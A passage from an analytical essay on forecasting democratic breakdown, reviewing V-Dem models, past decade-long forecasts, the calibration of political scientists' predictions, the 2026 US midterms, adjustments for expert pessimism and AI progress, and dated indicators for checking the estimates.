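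The model did better than chance on two measures. Given one country that fell and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one that fell about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for a warning, about 45 percent of its warnings that a country would fall were correct, compared with 4 percent of random warnings.

Both measures test only whether the model ranks countries correctly. Doubling every probability would leave both scores unchanged, so they do not show whether a country with an estimated risk of 10 percent really has a 10 percent risk. The level of risk is hard to estimate because the share of countries with a transition varied from year to year between about 1.4 and 10 percent. A forecaster can use the model to judge whether Italy is in more danger than Japan, but should estimate the annual risk itself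 from a longer record.

V-Dem's second tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, forecasts large improvements and declines over two years in six areas: associational, economic, electoral, governing, individual and informational. Separate forecasts for each area are useful for studying AI, which could damage public information or the way officials govern long before a country changes class.

Another approach is to forecast each type of breakdown separately. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* (Djuve) presents monthly forecasts for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalization led by rulers. The models are trained on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years and start from the predictors in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020). Many of these changes ended autocracies, so the overall risk of breakdown is not the risk to democracy. Separate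 forecasts could still help because AI might make self-coups easier and uprisings harder, and a forecast of the total risk alone might not show either change if they cancelled out.

All of these models depend on past warning signs remaining predictive. Bowlsby and colleagues found that a leading model of political instability lost predictive power because the causes of instability had changed. The same could happen to any model trained before advanced AI. V-Dem's test forecasts cover the 2010s, so their success shows only that the model worked under the pressures of that decade. A forecaster should check each year whether such a model still beats the base rate, and rely on it less if its advantage shrinks.

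### A ten-year forecast made in 2007

Few people have published decade-long forecasts of democracy and later checked them. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, reviewed forecasts that he and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council had made for 2010 to 2020. They expected countries with very young populations to struggle to stay democratic, because demand for jobs and schools grows faster than governments can meet it. They expected countries with a median age of about 26 to 40 to have better prospects. They counted a country as a liberal democracy if Freedom House rated it "free".

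| Forecast for 2010 to 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one of Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt becomes free | Tunisia did, in 2014 |
| At least one of Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela becomes free | None did, and Venezuela fell to "not free" |
| Benin, Ghana and Mali all stop being free | Benin and Mali did, but Ghana did not |

Most regional experts had dismissed the North African forecast, and many analysts thought Mali's democracy was secure until junior officers overthrew it in 2012. But Latin America specialists had found the failed South American forecast plausible. Tunisia's success was fragile, and its president dismissed the government seven months after the period ended.

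Three forecasts are too few to establish a track record, but the West African one shows how certainty can worsen a forecast's score. If we treat it as a 100 percent chance for each country, its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored at 50 percent each. At 80 percent each, it would have scored 0.24.

Cincotta's mistakes were mostly to expect too much liberalization in a decade when democracy was retreating. He writes that the period exposed unforeseen weaknesses in democracies with older populations. Hungary, Serbia and Montenegro lost their "free" rating, and the United States kept its rating but its score fell. His method worked best for young, poor democracies and gave little warning about older, richer ones. The regressions on income and experience may have the same weakness, since they also predict little risk for rich, established democracies.

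One of the inputs was also wrong. Egypt's birth rate fell more slowly than the UN had projected in 2006, so the country was still in the youthful group when the decade ended. AI progress is much harder to project than population, so a forecast of democracy that depends on AI progress will have a larger error from its inputs.

### Political scientists expected more harm than occurred

The best evidence about experts' accuracy comes from Bright Line Watch's surveys of political scientists. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 harmful events in the United States whose outcomes were known, with an average of 254 forecasts for each. The average forecast was about 45 percent, but only 22 percent of the events occurred. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the average forecast was 44 percent and 11 percent of the events occurred.

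Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group, though they still overestimated by almost 20 percentage points. Experts who had answered ten or more surveys were more accurate than those who had answered one or two. The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did only slightly better than if they had said 50 percent every time. These results are a reason to prefer experienced specialists to a general panel, but not to pick only the optimists, who may have done well because this period turned out better than people feared.

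Little found that the bias was small for unlikely events and large for likely ones:

| Probability an expert gave | How often the events happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (5% on average) | 3% |
| 40% to 50% | Under 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

Combining the experts' forecasts helped. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50 percent chance, only one occurred. Of the 16 with a median above 75 percent, 13 did. If 15 of the 69 events occurred, as the overall rate of 22 percent implies, then only about one of the 13 with medians from 50 to 75 percent did, so the experts judged this middle range poorly even though they were good at picking out near-certain events.

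Little proposes replacing each median forecast with the rate at which events with similar forecasts had occurred. A 70 percent forecast that Donald Trump would create a board to review generals became 41 percent. A 50 percent forecast that the Senate's parliamentarian would lose her post by June 2025 became 14 percent.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
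| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, adjusted | 0.10 |

Little compares these scores with 0.25, but the base rate is a harder test. A forecaster who gave every event a 22 percent chance would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17. The individual experts did worse than that, and the unadjusted median only matched it. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knew beforehand that 22 percent of the events would happen. But the adjusted score has a similar advantage, because Little estimated the correction from the same 69 events he scored it on, and it would probably do worse on new ones.

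### Whether the pattern held in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence is mixed. Bright Line Watch uses a forecasting tournament on Metaculus to track possible events that would harm American democracy. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events listed for 2025 and 2026 had happened. Most were actions by the executive branch, such as pardoning allies, investigating universities and targeting the president's critics. Seven of the 11 were confirmed after the tournament opened. These were the five that forecasters had considered most likely and two to which they had given only 13 and 7 percent chances.

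Both of those forecasts were low because the forecasters had not followed the news. In one case, a retired vice admiral had already begun a campaign for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which met the written criteria. AI forecasting systems spotted both events, but they also made forecasts that were too high. One gave a 98 percent chance, compared with 3 percent from Metaculus forecasters, that a state had repealed a law protecting people from abusive lawsuits. It relied on evidence that Bright Line Watch did not accept.

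The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 went better than many experts feared. Political scientists surveyed before the vote widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results, according to *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026). That did not happen in the first days after the vote, and Trump said he would accept the outcome. *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he later backed away from this, but that losing Republican candidates quickly conceded and the federal interference many Democrats feared did not occur.

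Adjusted forecasts did well here. The experts' forecasts, corrected for pessimism, gave a 14 percent chance that two or more losing candidates in close races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede. Metaculus forecasters gave 17 percent, and three AI systems gave between 26 and 42 percent. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*, Rakich (2026) surveyed a separate group of specialists, who thought that federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that any result would be overturned.

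The election was not a hard test, however. Brendan Nyhan, who helps run Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that the Democrats' victory was so clear that it was difficult to deny. A close election might have gone differently. The experts' pessimism seems to have persisted about whether an election would hold, but the tournament gives less reason to discount warnings about what a president can do without anyone else's agreement, so a forecaster should correct those warnings less.

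### Errors about AI push the other way

Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, as Todd's review found, but the size of the error varies greatly between tests. The median forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI checked were mostly accurate. The one clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their explanations, forecasters had failed to extend the existing trend and had expected companies to be more reluctant to report high scores.

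Experts who underestimate AI progress give the rapid scenario too little weight, which lowers their estimate of the overall risk to democracy. They may also underestimate the risk within that scenario, because an expert who finds rapid progress hard to believe may picture a milder version than the one described. Too much pessimism about politics would raise that conditional estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25 percent chance of four or more authoritarian countries under rapid progress. That figure could contain both errors, and nobody has measured either for this kind of question.

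### Correcting the estimate

The correction for pessimism should apply only to the multipliers and the seizure probability, which are judgments and account for all the risk that AI adds. The base rate doesn't need correcting because it comes from historians' counts of breakdowns, which experts' pessimism about the future did not inflate. In Little's data, events that experts considered 5 percent likely happened 3 percent of the time, which suggests multiplying forecasts under 10 percent by about 0.6.

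For a rich, long-established democracy, the central values give these results over 15 years:

| Weight of rapid progress | Without the correction | With AI's added risk multiplied by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| 45% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 10.2% | 7.9% |

The 23 percent weight comes from the 2025 expert panel. The 45 percent weight is the one chosen earlier. It already allows for faster progress, so raising it again for that reason would count the same evidence twice. Moving from 23 to 45 percent and also correcting for pessimism changes the result from 7.6 to 7.2 percent, because the two corrections almost cancel. Making only one of them would give 6.3 or 9.1 percent, depending on which was made.

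The factor of 0.6 is a rough guide here, because it comes from political scientists' forecasts of what American politicians would do within months or a few years. A forecaster could sensibly publish 9 percent as the main estimate and 7 percent as the estimate corrected for pessimism. The difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty about the base rate.

Forecasts over longer periods need wider ranges. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that experts' accuracy fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where they had no advantage even in the short run. Democratic breakdown may be one of those subjects, since Little's individual experts were no more accurate than a constant forecast of 22 percent.

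The United States is an example of how quickly the range should grow. Its starting risk of 1.1 percent a year gives about a 2 percent chance of breakdown within two years. If the decline fades, so that the annual risk drops to 0.7 percent after five years and 0.3 percent after ten, the chance of breakdown within 15 years is 10 percent. If the annual risk instead rises to 2 percent after five years, that chance is 23 percent. The two paths are identical for the first five years, so even a perfect estimate of today's risk would leave that gap. These figures leave out AI, which widens the gap further.

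### Indicators with dates

A forecaster can find out well before 2041 whether the inputs are going wrong, but only by writing down the tests beforehand. The political scientist Frances Lee did this for the midterms in a September article, which predicted that the election would follow the normal midterm pattern (Sides 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*). She called her position "falsifiable optimism", and readers knew what would have proved her wrong. Afterwards she thought she had been too cautious. Her prediction can't be given a Brier score because she didn't state a probability.

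Four indicators would test different parts of the American forecast by the end of 2028:

1. **The EIU score for 2026, due in early 2027.** The score for 2025 was 7.65. Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) showed an estimate of 7.37 from 94 forecasters. A score of 7.65 or more would be another sign of excess pessimism, and one below 7.37 would suggest that the decline is faster than they expected.
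2. **V-Dem's score for legislative constraints in 2027, due around March 2028.** This score fell by a third in 2025. Democrats now control both chambers of Congress, so it should recover. If it stays at the 2025 level even with the opposition in charge, the damage to Congress's powers is probably lasting, and the base rate should rise.
3. **An order not to enforce a court ruling, in 2027 or 2028.** The tournament asks whether the president or another executive official will direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave this 45 percent, while the adjusted experts and the AI systems gave between 11 and 24 percent. A "yes" would raise both the base rate and the seizure probability, because courts depend on officials to carry out their orders.
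4. **The length of tasks that AI can complete, at the end of 2027.** If the length keeps doubling every 3.6 months from one working week, it will reach about 13 weeks. At half that pace it would be under four. METR's first measurement for a model released by then could settle this: a result above eight weeks would raise the weight of rapid progress, and a result below four would lower it.

Fewer forecasts exist for other countries, but International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on 173 countries. Analysts rate each event on a five-point scale from exceptionally positive to exceptionally negative. A forecaster could predict the number of exceptionally negative events in Germany or India during 2027 and check the prediction soon after the year ends.

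The forecaster should also state in advance how much each result would change the estimate. Suppose the American decline is equally likely to be reversing, with an annual risk of 0.3 percent, or continuing, with a risk of 2 percent. The average risk is then 1.15 percent. Suppose also that an order not to enforce a court ruling has a 10 percent chance of being issued by the end of 2028 if the decline is reversing and a 40 percent chance if it is continuing. If the order comes, the probability that the decline is continuing rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the annual risk rises to about 1.7 percent. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 40 percent and the risk to about 1 percent. The 10 and 40 percent figures are judgments, but publishing them now would stop the forecaster from deciding in 2029 that the result had never mattered.
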